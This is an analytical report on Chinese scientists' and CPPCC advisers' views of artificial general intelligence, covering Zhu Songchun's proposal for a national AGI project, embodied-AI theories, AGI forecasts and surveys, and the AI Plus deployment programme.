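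- 通智芯片, which is designing what it calls the world's first dedicated AGI chip, has raised nearly 100 million yuan.

The brochure doesn't give Zhu's or BIGAI's stake in these companies, and it dates from three years after the proposal, so the companies' fundraising doesn't show what Zhu had in mind in 2023. Still, a national AGI project would probably have helped companies like these.

Zhu stood to gain from a national AGI project, but that does not make him insincere. He had founded an institute for general AI more than two years before ChatGPT, when the subject was much less fashionable, and someone who thinks AGI is the most important technology of the century would naturally want both a national project and a part in it. Still, the proposal would be stronger evidence of expert opinion if scientists with nothing to gain had supported the same plan.

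### From a national project to a Chinese route

In early 2024, Zhu returned to the subject in a public science lecture on general AI at the CPPCC. More than 800 people attended, including university students and researchers, according to *CPPCC hosts science lecture on general AI* (Zhang, 2024). Some worried that outsiders could attack AI systems, or asked how people would keep control of them. Zhu answered with practical examples. The article does not describe these examples, but it does show that control was discussed at an official CPPCC event.

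At an official CPPCC group interview with journalists on 10 March 2024, he still described general AI as a race of the highest importance to the nation, but said the way to win it was to train talented people (Global Times' *China to chart AI exploration path aligned with national reality*, 2024). He also called general AI a typical example of "new quality productive forces", Xi's slogan for growth led by advanced technology. In his statement for the CPPCC's English website (China Daily's *What CPPCC members say*, 2024), he hoped for a path that suited China's conditions and allowed AGI to develop safely for everyone's benefit, but he didn't explain what safe development would require.

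None of these reports repeats the comparison with the bomb. Zhu may have changed his mind, or he may have thought it unsuitable for an official appearance before foreign reporters. He also had less to ask for by then. CGTN (2024) reported that he said China was already building a strategic force in the field, and gave as examples the teaching programmes he had helped to start.

By January 2025 his argument had broadened. He told Yuan that the contest over general AI was also a struggle to control the "narrative". He thought Americans had convinced other countries that data, computing power and chips were barriers they could never overcome, and that this belief drew capital to the United States and made companies elsewhere more cautious. He criticised Chinese companies for rushing out imitations during what the press called the "Battle of the Hundred Models" in 2023, and wanted "powerful teams"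 under a new organisational model. *‘Giving machines a heart’* (Cai, 2025) reports that two months later he warned of "chaotic investment" in AI.

This fits awkwardly with the 2023 proposal, which cited Microsoft's billions as a reason for alarm. Zhu can hold both positions if he thinks the state should spend heavily on an approach different from the American one. However, he also told Yuan that no single path leads to general AI and that innovation should not be confined to one approach. This sensible advice weakens the case for a project modelled on the bomb programme, unless the project funded several competing approaches.

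CSET translated Zhu's 通用人工智能 as "general purpose AI," but Zhu probably means "artificial general intelligence." He compares his systems with children and wants them to have values of their own, and BIGAI's logo combines the letters A, G and I.

### What the state granted

Official support for Zhu's work began before the proposal. According to Peking University's *最强联合PLUS！北大清华通用人工智能实验班开启！*, he led the experimental AGI classes at both Peking University, where teaching began in spring 2021, and Tsinghua, which was then recruiting its first students. He made the proposal two years later, so these programmes cannot have resulted from it.

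In 2023 the science ministry approved the national key laboratory that BIGAI runs with Peking University, and made Zhu its director. With the education ministry's backing, BIGAI also started a joint doctoral programme, which eight more universities had joined by the end of the year. Each student has one supervisor at a university and another at BIGAI, and the programme's goal, according to the brochure, is to overcome the limits of AI that relies on big data. This is the clearest case of the state paying for Zhu's route in particular. The brochure does not give the month of either approval, and planning for both schemes may well have begun before March.

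The city of Beijing has steadily supported BIGAI. The institute has two city-level key laboratories, one for AI safety and standards and one for embodied AI, and the city's government work report of January 2025 mentioned Tongtong. The city's 2023 documents on general AI were mostly about large models but also allowed for work like BIGAI's. In 2025 the Party's Central Committee and the State Council named Zhu a National Model Worker for his contribution to AI innovation and its industrial use. The brochure doesn't state how much public money BIGAI receives, but it lists the institute's current work in more than 20 industries, including helping teachers prepare lessons and listening for leaks in aluminium plants.

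Evidence of a national AGI project is harder to find. The Politburo called for attention to general AI less than two months after the proposal, but so many people were discussing ChatGPT by then that the timing is little evidence of Zhu's influence. The CPPCC's previous National Committee filed 23,818 proposals in five years, according to PwC's *China Two Sessions Observation 2023* (2023). BIGAI's brochure lists the institute's honours at length but does not mention this proposal or any official reply.

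A year later, China Daily's *Deputy calls for national plan for AGI development in the country* (2024) reported that an NPC deputy was still asking for a national plan. The newspaper described AGI as AI that could write essays, find bugs in programs and draw up business plans. ChatGPT could already do these things, so the deputy may have wanted something quite different from Zhu's project. That same month, Wu Zhaohui, a vice-minister of science, described central policy at a forum in Beijing. The China Development Research Foundation's summary of his speech (2024) covers the AI Plus programme and research from basic theory to applications. The 2026 five-year plan mentioned AGI in only one clause.

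CSET's *Chinese Critiques of Large Language Models* nevertheless calls general AI a "state-sponsored goal" in China and says that significant resources go to alternatives to large language models. This doesn't require a single project, since ministries and cities can fund many laboratories without putting anyone in charge of reaching AGI. The nearest thing to a wider programme may be in Wuhan, where the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, Huawei and a local development zone have worked together. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* describes a trial there of AI that learns by acting in real surroundings, with plans to extend it nationwide. Beijing could also be running an unannounced project, as it kept much of the work on Two Bombs, One Satellite secret for years.

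## How advisers think AGI will be reached, and when

Zhu Songchun's doubts about large language models seem much more common among senior Chinese scientists than his idea of a national project. Many of them think AI won't become general until it has a body, meaning a robot, a vehicle or some other machine through which it can act and observe the results. This is called embodied AI (具身智能). *China's Embodied AI* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2025) collects ten statements about it from Chinese researchers, including a former vice-minister of science and other members of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. All ten are favourable, so they show that the idea is respectable in China but not how many researchers reject it.

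The basic argument is that a language model learns from what people have written about the world, and people leave out a great deal, such as how hard to grip each kind of cup. In *具身智能发展趋势与展望*, Zheng Nanning and colleagues (2025) write that object-recognition software trained on a fixed dataset does badly on objects outside it, whereas a robot can interact with an unfamiliar object and adjust. Zheng, who works on pattern recognition and intelligent systems at Xi'an Jiaotong University, wrote the paper for a Chinese Academy of Engineering advisory project a few months after he briefed the Politburo.

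### How the loop works

Zhang Peng, chief executive of the AI company Z.ai, described the process in an interview that Qian quotes. Developers build a "brain" that understands language and images, and then give it hands and feet. It predicts what will happen in the world, acts, and learns from the result. Zheng and colleagues describe much the same cycle in more technical terms. A household robot that has to clear a glass from a table would go through it like this:

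1. The robot takes in the scene. Its model combines the spoken request with camera images, distances and signals from touch sensors, and turns them into something it can use, such as "a glass, half full, near the edge".
2. A world model predicts the results of possible actions. Ordinary reasoning models search through steps expressed in language. A world model predicts how the surroundings will change, for instance that the glass will tip over if the robot pushes it near the rim.
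3. The robot acts. Chinese developers often divide this work between a "brain" that plans and a "cerebellum" that controls movement.
4. The result trains the model again. If the glass slips, the failed grip becomes new data, and developers or the system itself use it to correct both the prediction and the movement. The next attempt starts from a slightly better model.

The fourth step, which would let the robot improve through its own experience, is the least developed. Zheng and colleagues wrote in 2025 that most existing methods trained robots by imitation in simulations, which still reproduced complicated objects and physical contact poorly. They want future models to combine three kinds of knowledge that developers now mostly handle separately: sensor data, the system's inferences, and the effects of its movements. They also want these models to learn cause and effect, because a robot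 that has learned only which events tend to occur together can behave unpredictably in new surroundings.

### Where the scientists agree and differ

Most of the scientists in this group expect to build on large models. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University worked on embodied AI in the 1980s. According to Qian, he now expects three stages on the way to AGI: language models interact with people, then AI agents interact with virtual surroundings, and finally machines interact with the physical world. Zhou Bowen, director of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, also puts physical interaction in the final stage. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, said in 2023 that embodied AGI was the next step after large language models, but he thinks large models will remain the foundation for whatever follows.

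Zhang Bo's first two stages need no robots. If AI systems get physical bodies only in the last stage, much of the earlier work looks like what American laboratories are already doing.

Zhang Yaqin, who founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research, listed five directions for large models in his essay *人工智能发展的一些观点* (2024): handling many kinds of data, acting autonomously, running on phones and other small devices, controlling physical machines, and connecting with the human brain and other living things. He expected information, physical and biological intelligence to merge eventually. Hannas and colleagues report that he also criticizes language models for wasting computing power and for failing to "truly understand the physical world".

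Advisers differ on whether AGI requires a physical body. Tan Tieniu, a member of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, calls embodied intelligence "the only way" for AI to develop sustainably. Huang Tiejun, founder of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a state-backed laboratory, names three possible routes to AGI: large models trained on big data, embodied models, and imitation of the brain. The Chinese abstract of Zheng's paper calls embodied intelligence "one of the key paths" to AI's goal, while the English abstract calls it "a dominant way". The Chinese wording is probably closer to his view, since he and his colleagues write in the main text that combining generative AI with embodied intelligence is one of the effective routes to general AI.

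Zhang Bo doesn't think giving AI a body is enough to reach AGI either. In *迈向第三代人工智能* (2020), he and his Tsinghua colleagues Zhu Jun and Su Hang argued that AI had to combine neural networks with the older method of writing explicit symbols and rules, because they thought neither could reach real human intelligence alone.

Zhu's position is the most distinctive, because the body he has in mind can be simulated. In remarks to CGTN, transcribed in Geopolitechs' *What is AGI*, he said his simulated girl, Tongtong, began in a small room with a desk and some toys. His team then gave her a three-bedroom flat, parents and grandparents, a younger brother, a kindergarten and finally a town, where one of her tasks was to find out who was responsible for a cat. Zhu thinks she needs other people as much as she needs objects. *The Tong Test*, the paper behind his institute's test, accordingly proposes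 judging AGI by how a system handles physical and social situations as they change. His group is trying the idea on a larger scale in Wuhan, where, according to CSET, researchers are building a "social simulator" of millions of virtual people to help officials manage the city while the AI learns.

Zhu also told CGTN that most people at companies who talk about AGI have not researched it deeply and use the term to raise money. His warning is fair, and it also applies to claims made by the companies around his own institute.

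Embodied AGI also has critics in China. In *圣杯战争* ("The Grail War"), the philosophers Xue Shaohua and Liu Xiaoli say that three obsessions drive up the demand for computing power: aligning AI with people, having it understand the world, and making it both embodied and general. They think the third is paradoxical, and recommend systems that understand and act well within a particular environment. Their objection is plausible, because a body that is good at climbing stairs may be useless underwater, so experience gained through one body might not produce an intelligence that is general in every setting.

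### Why a body might mean a long wait

If general intelligence has to be learned in the physical world, and such learning is slow, then AGI is further away than American laboratories suggest. Qian reaches roughly this conclusion when she writes that the Chinese loop is "far slower to close" than the software loop. The scientists don't usually argue this way. Zheng and colleagues discuss the difficulties at length without predicting when anyone will overcome them.

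There is good evidence that physical learning is slow at present. Language models had the internet to learn from, but robots have no ready-made equivalent. According to Zheng and colleagues, the available data are scarce, uneven in quality and often limited to one type of sensor, and Chinese companies and institutes do not share what they have. Hao Jianye, Tang Hongyao and Zheng Yan (2026), in *具身智能的关键挑战和技术*, likewise list the difficulty of collecting data, building models and making training efficient. One response is to have hundreds of robots practise household or factory tasks in a hall, partly under remote control by people. Chinese local governments have paid for such "boot camps". A centre in Shanghai hoped to collect 10 million items of physical data by the end of 2025.

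But robots, unlike a child, can learn with more than one body. Hannas and colleagues point out that networked machines can share what each has learned, so a thousand robots could together gather several years' experience in a day. Simulated robots can practise faster than real ones. Zhu, whose agent runs in a simulation, therefore has less reason than Zheng to think that AGI depends on robots, though an agent can learn from a simulation only what its designers have managed to put into it. Physical learning may not remain slow once there are large numbers of capable robots, or much better simulators.

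The claim that general intelligence needs a body at all is harder to defend. It is plausible for cooking, nursing and repairing pipes, but much weaker for mathematics, law or programming. An OpenAI model with no body reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. Zheng and colleagues wrote that systems trained on static data can only work in simple, tightly constrained settings. That reasonably described most industrial robots, but it was already out of date for language models that write and test software.

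Predictions of when AGI will arrive therefore depend heavily on how it is defined. If AGI means matching people across most cognitive tasks, a system could qualify while being unable to pick up a glass. According to Qian, Zheng means a machine that can perceive, act in and adapt to the physical and social world, and the same system would fail that standard. Hannas and colleagues quote the researchers Wang Yequan and Sun Aixin, who report that embodiment is widely seen either as an essential route to AGI or as part of its definition. Someone whose definition requires embodiment will expect AGI later than someone whose definition covers only cognitive tasks, even if both expect the same machines in the same years.

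### Self-improvement through code

Leading American laboratories expect a faster route through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that produces better AI systems. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025, including people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Seventeen described a similar progression, in which AI first becomes very good at programming, then takes over parts of AI research, and eventually carries out whole research projects. Academics were more sceptical than company researchers about explosive growth. The sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously, because the interviewers looked for authors who had written about it and only 25 of the 182 they invited agreed to take part.

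This route is a serious problem for the embodied argument because programming also provides feedback. A model can run a program, see whether it crashes or passes its tests, and learn from the result within seconds. Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, argues that AI cannot keep improving on static data, because such data contain only what people have already expressed. That is a good objection to training on old text alone, but it doesn't apply to an agent that writes and runs new programs. Zhang Bo's second stage, in which agents interact with virtual surroundings, could include this kind of learning.

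Some Chinese organisations are already working on something similar. Qian reports two striking claims:

- In February 2026, the company MiniMax said that AI was generating 80 percent of the new code it committed, meaning the code its developers added to their shared programs.
- In September 2025, the Shanghai Innovation Institute, a state-backed laboratory, said that its system had discovered more than 100 new neural-network designs in two days. The institute also said that it automatically records how its agents use tools and feeds those records back into training, which it calls a "self-evolving closed loop".

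Both organisations reported these results about themselves, and Qian does not cite an outside check. Even if the figures are accurate, a model can write most of a company's code while people still decide what to build, choose the experiments and correct the mistakes, and those tasks may take up most of the time. A hundred new network designs are of little use if none of them beats existing designs in a large model. The claims show that at least two Chinese organisations use AI to develop AI, but not that each generation of AI is speeding up the development of the next.

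Neither the Shanghai institute nor MiniMax used the Chinese term for recursive self-improvement (递归自我改进). The institute linked its work to the national AI Plus programme, while other Chinese companies regarded MiniMax as purely commercial. The start-ups Z.ai and Moonshot are also putting more effort into coding agents, and Qian sees nothing secretive in this.

Wang Zhongyuan, BAAI's director, regards interaction with people in the physical world as a key ability for AGI, but his laboratory also builds research software. *AI进化加速 智能体迎来应用落地期* (Zheng Cuiying, 2026) reports that in June 2026 BAAI released AREX, an agent that searches the literature, develops ideas, designs experiments, checks results and writes papers. BAAI presented it as a tool for basic science, and a launch announcement is weak evidence of how well it works. An agent that could do all of this reliably could presumably do some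 AI research as well.

Zhang Yaqin's 2024 essay is perhaps the best evidence that the two routes are compatible. He describes agents that plan their own tasks, write code, and upgrade and optimise themselves. He therefore expected some self-improvement through software, though he also thinks AI must move into machines and living bodies. In a 2025 conference speech, Zheng also described a loop in which a system receives a broad goal, divides it into tasks, acts, and uses the results to adjust its behaviour. Such a system could work inside a computer or a robot.

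The software route could also shorten the physical one. If AI became good at research, developers could use it to design better simulators and more efficient ways for robots to learn. They would still have to manufacture the robots and wait for real experiments to finish. But the argument that AGI is far off because it requires physical learning assumes that such learning will stay about as slow as it has been. By early 2026 that assumption looked risky, because Chinese and American companies were both handing more of their programming to AI.

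### Scarce chips as another explanation

Chinese scientists may find the embodied theory attractive partly because China has fewer advanced chips than the United States. That shortage puts China at a disadvantage if AGI depends mainly on enormous numbers of coding agents and training runs. China's strong manufacturing base would help if AGI depends instead on robots and factories, and the longer wait would give it time to improve its chips. Qian suggests that this incentive developed alongside official interest in practical AI and the scientists' sincere beliefs.

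Chinese researchers discuss the country's chip shortage openly. Miao Qinghai and colleagues found in *从基础智能到通用智能* (2024) that China lagged behind the United States in computing power, data and algorithms, and they recommended more energy-efficient computing and models for particular professions. Li Guojie, chief scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Computing Technology, discussed in *智能计算技术的历史性突破与巨大挑战* (2025) how to get out of the shortage and whether larger models were reaching a ceiling, which researchers who cannot get more chips have an obvious reason to hope for.

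Chip scarcity is unlikely to be the only reason for Chinese interest in embodied AI, because that interest predates US export controls. Zhang Bo was studying embodied AI about four decades ago, and Tsinghua opened a national laboratory for intelligent systems in 1988. Zhu founded his institute in 2020, two years before the United States imposed broad controls on sales of advanced AI chips to China. Scarcity more convincingly explains why the idea spread. According to Hannas and colleagues, Chinese papers on embodied AI began a sustained rise in 2023 and jumped in the second quarter of 2025. But ChatGPT, cheaper robots and new government funding arrived in the same period, and publication counts cannot separate their effects from those of scarcity.

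Government money is itself a considerable incentive. Beijing's plan for 2025–2027 aims for 10,000 embodied robots and an industry worth 100 billion yuan, and one district of the city has 297 companies in the field. Zheng and colleagues, who had a professional interest in the subject, asked for a national innovation centre and steadier research funding.

Embodied AI also depends on chips. Zheng and colleagues note that training the large models behind modern robots takes thousands or tens of thousands of high-end processors, and that each robot then needs its own efficient chip. A country short of chips would save some computing power by avoiding an all-out race in language models, but it would still need a lot. A theory that suits a country's circumstances can still be true, and Qian points out that American companies with plenty of chips have likewise settled on a theory in which chips are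 decisive.

### Forecasts with dates

No official Chinese body appears to have published a date by which it expects AGI. The five-year plan's clause on AGI sets no deadline. The national guide to grading embodied intelligence, issued in October 2024, puts AGI at its fifth and last stage. Individual scientists rarely give a year either.

The clearest estimate comes from a talk on large models on the website of Zhang Yaqin's institute at Tsinghua. The speaker said that ChatGPT had lit the way to general AI but that reaching it might take ten or even twenty years. The text gives no date or speaker's name, but parts of it match Zhang's 2024 essay almost word for word, so he was probably the speaker. *'ChatGPT Moment' for Physical AI Is About Five Years Away, Expert Says* (Ge, 2026) reports a narrower forecast that Zhang made in June 2026, about a breakthrough in machines that act in the physical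 world. He expected self-driving vehicles to become the first commercial use.

The table lists these forecasts first, and then those of company heads.

| Speaker | Role | Date | What the speaker was describing | Year or period given |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probably Zhang Yaqin | Academic: dean of a Tsinghua AI institute | Undated, after ChatGPT's release | "True" general AI, without a definition | 10 or even 20 years away |
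| Zhang Yaqin | Academic: chair professor at Tsinghua | June 2026 | A ChatGPT-style breakthrough in physical AI | About 5 years away, or roughly 2031 |
| Zheng Nanning | Academic: professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University | 2025 | Machines that think and act like people | None |
| Wu Yongming | Company: chief executive of Alibaba | By December 2025 | AI that improves itself until it surpasses people | None |
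| Dario Amodei | Company: co-founder of Anthropic | January 2026 | AI that does most or all of a software engineer's work | 6 to 12 months away |
| Sam Altman | Company: co-founder of OpenAI | By early 2026 | Fully automated AI that builds its own successor | 2028 |

Only the first forecast uses the term AGI, so the table is not evidence that Chinese and American experts disagree about a single event. Amodei and Altman were describing steps they think will lead to AGI. They also raise money from investors. So do the Chinese founders in Qian's article, who name AGI as a goal but give no year in their quoted remarks. Professors have less to gain from an early date, but those who work on robots have some reason to prefer a theory in which robots matter.

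### What Chinese researchers said in a survey

The best available survey for judging whether these scientists are typical is old. Zeng and Sun (2023), in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, collected 1,032 valid responses between May and July 2021, well before ChatGPT. They published the questionnaire online and spread it through WeChat, so the sample was not random. About 29 percent of respondents did AI research or development, 27 percent worked in other natural sciences, 5 percent were scholars in the humanities and social sciences, and the rest had other occupations. Respondents included 63 invited experts with honours from Chinese AI and computing societies or from BAAI.

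The survey asked "When do you expect Strong AI to be developed?" and defined strong AI to include both superintelligence and AGI that can "complete all tasks that humans can accomplish". More people chose 2050 than any other answer, and "after 2120" came second. In total, 89 percent chose some date, including 2050, but Zeng and Sun's summary misleadingly says that around 90 percent considered the period after 2120 more promising. Some of the people who chose "after 2120" may have meant never, because only about three quarters of respondents thought that strong AI could be achieved.

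The invited experts were also asked which animal's level of intelligence an autonomous AI could reach by 2030. About 21 percent chose a fruit fly and 16 percent a rat. Fewer than 5 percent, or about three people, chose a human.

Zeng and Sun concluded that Chinese respondents expected strong AI somewhat later than people abroad, but their comparison doesn't show this. They compared their 90 percent figure with one from a survey by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, and the two figures measure different things. According to AI Impacts' *Walsh 2017 survey*, Walsh asked 849 people for the years by which there was a 10, 50 and 90 percent probability that a computer could do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". The median AI expert gave 2061 for 50 percent and 2109 for 90 percent. The year 2109 is therefore when a typical expert would be 90 percent sure, not the year by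 which 90 percent of experts expected it. Walsh's standard was also lower, since "most professions" is less demanding than "all tasks".

Opinions elsewhere changed quickly after 2021. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reports that the median date AI researchers gave for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2060 in a 2022 survey and 2047 in a similar survey a year later. The review also warns that answers can vary greatly with a question's wording and that experts have no track record in predicting AGI. Chinese opinion may have moved as much, but no later survey of Chinese researchers seems to have asked for a date. Corvino and Li (2024), in *Survey*, questioned 1,028 students at Tsinghua and Peking University in April 2024, but they asked about the risks of AI, and few of the students are likely to have had much influence on policy.

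If the Tsinghua speaker gave the estimate of ten or twenty years in 2023 or 2024, it implies a date between 2033 and 2044, which is earlier than the 2023 survey's international median of 2047. The large gap in forecasts is between the heads of American AI companies and most other people who have answered such questions, including many researchers outside China.

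## Deploying AI first: the AI Plus consultations and the dispute over Beijing's aims

Many senior Chinese scientists believe AGI will have to wait until machines can learn in the physical world. In the meantime, the government's main plan for using existing AI is AI Plus (人工智能+), the national programme to spread AI through the economy. The programme appeared in the government's annual work report in 2024, and the State Council set targets for it in August 2025. Some foreign analysts take this emphasis on practical use as a sign that Beijing isn't racing to build AGI, while others think it is part of Beijing's plan to build it.

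### The argument for using AI first

Wang Jian, who founded Alibaba's cloud business and sits on the CPPCC, made the argument in an interview during the March 2026 session. China Daily's *China's AI development strategy focuses on societal impact and economic growth* (2026) reports him saying that China cares about AI's wider role in social progress as well as the technology and its particular uses. He expects that once AI raises employment and growth in more industries, those gains will push the technology forward. He gave paper and electricity as examples of inventions that led to new products and new kinds of jobs.

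Wang didn't explain how the second half of this would work, but there are some plausible ways it could. Companies that earn money from AI could fund more research, and their customers could discover where the models fail. Factories could also provide data that laboratories can't easily get elsewhere, which matters to anyone who thinks general intelligence requires physical experience. The electricity example is less helpful for AGI. Engineers improved generators and motors because people used them, but they didn't need to turn electricity into something else. If AGI requires a new idea, wider use of today's models may not produce it.

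The economist Justin Yifu Lin, a member of the CPPCC's Standing Committee, thinks AI Plus can help other industries jump ahead as China's car industry did. In Peking University's *Justin Yifu Lin* (2026), he describes China as a follower in petrol cars and a leader in electric vehicles and self-driving. Chen Xiaohong, a member of the Chinese Academy of Engineering, expects the programme to be a key driver of productivity up to 2030, according to China Daily's *'AI Plus' reshapes production paradigms* (2026). But Lin's example supports developing AI as well as deploying it. China leads in electric cars largely because Chinese companies make the cars and the batteries, and the nearest equivalent in AI would be making the best chips and models.

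The growth argument also depends on what people use AI for. In October 2026, figures circulated on the Chinese internet comparing how China and America use tokens, the small pieces of text, image or video that models process. Supposedly, 55 percent of China's tokens went to short AI dramas and video generation, while 58 percent of America's went to programming, research and business automation. Some people concluded that China was again using a technology for entertainment, as it had once used gunpowder for fireworks. According to the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao (2026), the Party newspaper People's Daily replied that video inherently uses many tokens and that the comparison ignored differences in totals and samples. That is a fair criticism of the figures, but it does not establish how much AI Plus has done for productivity.

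China's working-age population has been shrinking for more than a decade, which makes AI that can fill in for missing workers attractive. Official policy prioritizes jobs where workers are scarce or conditions are dangerous. At a press conference on 3 November 2026, the NDRC official Wang Ruomeng named mining, work at heights and disaster relief as early targets, according to ITHome (2026), a Chinese technology site.

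This part of the case assumes that AI will mostly fill jobs for which China lacks workers, rather than displace the workers it has. Wang Ruomeng's own examples make that doubtful, because they also include AI agents that check contracts, file customs declarations and assess insurance claims, which are jobs that many graduates would probably like. Lin believes that AI will create more jobs than it replaces. Chen Bo of the National University of Singapore told Lianhe Zaobao that a technological revolution can replace workers quickly, while new kinds of business take time to appear. In the same report, Xu Tianchen of the Economist Intelligence Unit raised a second worry, that total demand may fall if every company uses AI to cut costs. He thought the outcome would depend on whether AI creates enough new demand.

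CPPCC members and NPC deputies had begun to share such worries by March 2026. After DeepSeek's success a year earlier, they had thought mainly about applications, but some now talked more about the damage AI might do, according to United Daily News (2026), a Taiwanese newspaper. Qi Xiangdong, a CPPCC member who chairs the security company Qi'anxin, expected software agents on people's phones to disrupt society more than humanoid robots would. In October the State Council published draft guidance on keeping AI development friendly to employment.

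Chips are the other practical consideration. Training a leading model takes a very large number of processors working together, but a company can answer users' requests from many smaller sites. In early 2025, ChinaTalk cited an estimate that China had added more than a million AI chips the year before, but said that they sat in scattered clusters, many of them underused. Such hardware is poorly suited to training a giant model but fairly well suited to serving hospitals and factories.

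But China still faces the chip problem under AI Plus, because using AI also takes computing power. By March 2026 Chinese users were using more than 140 trillion tokens a day, according to Zhang Yunquan, a CPPCC member at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In its work report that month, the government promised very large computing clusters and a faster spread of AI agents. Xinmin Evening News (2026) noted that this was the first work report to mention agents.

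### What the State Council asked for

The main document of the AI Plus programme is the State Council's August 2025 "opinions" (意见), a term for policy instructions to ministries and local governments. The opinions cover six areas: science and technology, industry, consumption, public wellbeing, governance and international cooperation. China Electronics News (2025) describes their three stages.

| Year | Uptake of new smart devices and AI agents | Wider goal |
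|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Over 70 percent | AI deeply integrated into the six areas |
| 2030 | Over 90 percent | AI an important source of economic growth |
| 2035 | No figure | An "intelligent economy" and "intelligent society" |

The percentages may be easier to reach than they look. The newspaper's examples of smart devices are connected cars, AI phones and smart-home equipment, so much of the increase could come from people replacing old phones. A high figure would show that AI had become common, but would be weak evidence of how capable it was. None of the three stages requires human-level AI.

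The opinions also call for assessing AI's employment risks and directing innovation towards uses that are likely to create jobs, Lianhe Zaobao reported. Science comes first among the six areas and is where the programme comes closest to frontier research, since the opinions call for faster development of large scientific models.

Wang Ruomeng described three levels of work under the programme. Officials organise projects around particular tasks, such as the dangerous jobs mentioned above. They build national test centres for whole industries, including manufacturing, energy, transport and medicine, where companies can share computing power, models and data. They also write detailed plans and classifications for the industries to follow. The NDRC had counted more than 56,000 smart factories by then, but that figure doesn't measure how much better the factories work.

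On 16 October 2026 Premier Li Qiang chaired a State Council meeting that heard a progress report. According to Lianhe Zaobao, the meeting concluded that practical application should drive technical innovation. This is close to Wang Jian's argument, but it is weak evidence that he influenced the conclusion, because Xi had told the Politburo in April 2025 to stress application, almost a year before Wang's interview.

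### The CPPCC's two consultations

On 26 April 2024, before the programme had targets, Wang Huning chaired a remote consultation on using AI to modernise industry. He asked CPPCC members to study basic research and original innovation. They proposed more independent research, trials in many settings, and large models for particular industries, according to Xinhua's *CPPCC members discuss AI application* (2024). Xinhua's short account contains nothing about risk.

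The biweekly consultative meeting of 31 July 2026 was about the AI Plus programme. Wang opened by crediting the Party's Central Committee with improving China's AI since 2012. He described AI Plus as a major strategic decision the Committee had made, which left members to discuss only how to carry it out.

According to the CPPCC National Committee, Wang then told members to concentrate on independent innovation, the use of AI across industries, and the prevention of risks. He wanted in-depth research and suggestions on four matters:

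- the underlying support for AI, which in Chinese policy usually means chips, computing power and data;
- a wider range of uses, and more thorough use within each industry;
- regulation;
- an open environment for innovation.

The meeting was partly a request for advice, but he also called on the scientists and entrepreneurs among the members to play a bigger part in advancing the programme.

Officials from the NDRC, the science ministry and the industry ministry gave briefings and discussed the work with members. The Cyberspace Administration, which regulates public AI services, is not listed among them. Its absence suggests the meeting was mainly about industrial policy, though members also talked about regulation.

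The twelve speakers agreed that China needed better policies and industrial planning, and that AI should spread widely. They wanted the government to coordinate the upgrading of traditional industries, the growth of emerging ones and early work on future ones. On security, they called for better regulation, regular risk monitoring and early warnings, and they wanted the state to protect the "bottom line" (底线). They also wanted more international cooperation and a fair system of global governance. AGI does not appear in the readout.

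In Chinese policy language, a "bottom line" is a limit that officials must hold whatever else they give up. The readout doesn't define this one. It could cover anything from a leak of personal data to a system that people can no longer switch off, so the agreement committed the speakers to very little.

Most of the agreed wording had also appeared two weeks earlier, in Xi's speech at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference on 17 July. Xi named the same three tasks for traditional, emerging and future industries, in the same order. He also called for risk warnings, a firm security bottom line and broad agreement on global governance, according to HK01 (2026), a Hong Kong news site. On 30 July, the day before the CPPCC met, the Politburo called for deeper implementation of AI Plus and a better system for governing AI, as Yicai (2026) reported from Xinhua. The speakers may have drawn on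 Xi's speech, or officials may have summarised different remarks in approved language.

A provincial meeting suggests what such a summary could leave out. In May 2026 a Shaanxi newspaper printed named speeches from the province's own CPPCC consultation on AI Plus, with a section for replies from government departments. Xing Xin, speaking for the CPPCC of the city of Xi'an, asked the province to open its medical, weather, transport and satellite data to Xi'an first. Xing also wanted provincial funds to favour the city and major provincial projects to use locally made AI products. A national readout might have reduced all this to a line about improving data sharing. The speakers in Beijing may well have made requests just as specific, and just as useful to the places or companies they came from.

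### Five members in People's Daily

Seven weeks after the meeting, People's Daily began a series called 委员说AI ("Members on AI"). The first instalment, *以人为本 普惠发展* (2026), appeared on 17 September and contains interviews with five CPPCC members about development, security and access. It gives much more detail than the July readout, but none of the five members uses the term 通用人工智能 ("artificial general intelligence"). The third instalment, on education, had appeared by 19 November.

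Xu Xiaolan, a vice-chair of the Zhi Gong Party, one of China's eight smaller parties, wanted the country to seek its breakthrough in humanoid robots and embodied AI. She called for work on chips and world models, shared training grounds for robots, and open-source development. She said robots should start in orderly places such as factories and warehouses, then move on to homes and emergencies. She also warned local governments against duplicating low-quality training grounds. Much of her list matches what the scientists who favour embodied AI say AGI requires, but she presents it as industrial policy.

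Xu Lijin, who chairs a robotics group in the city of Wuhu, was the most critical. He said that the industry still lacked control over key hardware and software, that developers often built things the market didn't want, and that too many companies were competing with near-identical products. He asked for common rules on sharing data and open interfaces between systems. These measures would presumably benefit both his company and its rivals.

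Cheng Kai, head of the China Disabled Persons' Federation, talked about robot guide dogs, bionic hands and robotic wheelchairs. He wanted disabled people to take part in design from the start, and the government to subsidise devices that work. Zhou Hongyi of 360 wanted limits on what AI agents can do and human approval for critical actions. He also recommended using AI security models to control AI, which is close to his company's business.

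Zhang Yunquan came closest to discussing AGI. In People's Daily he said that the real question was no longer whether machines could think, but how people would control them and make them benefit the many. He was more likely echoing Xi, who had asked in July how people should live with machines once they begin to think, than claiming that machines already can. Zhang also repeated Xi's promises of 5,000 training places for developing countries and a weather-warning system for 30 of them.

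### Does Beijing want AGI?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge professor, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, argued in The Wire China in 2025 that China does not appear to be racing towards AGI. They found that its leaders had not made AGI a national priority or target, and that most influential advisers doubted it was imminent. The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, written later that year, calls AGI a top-priority project. Qian's description of Beijing as "AGI-curious" falls between these two views.

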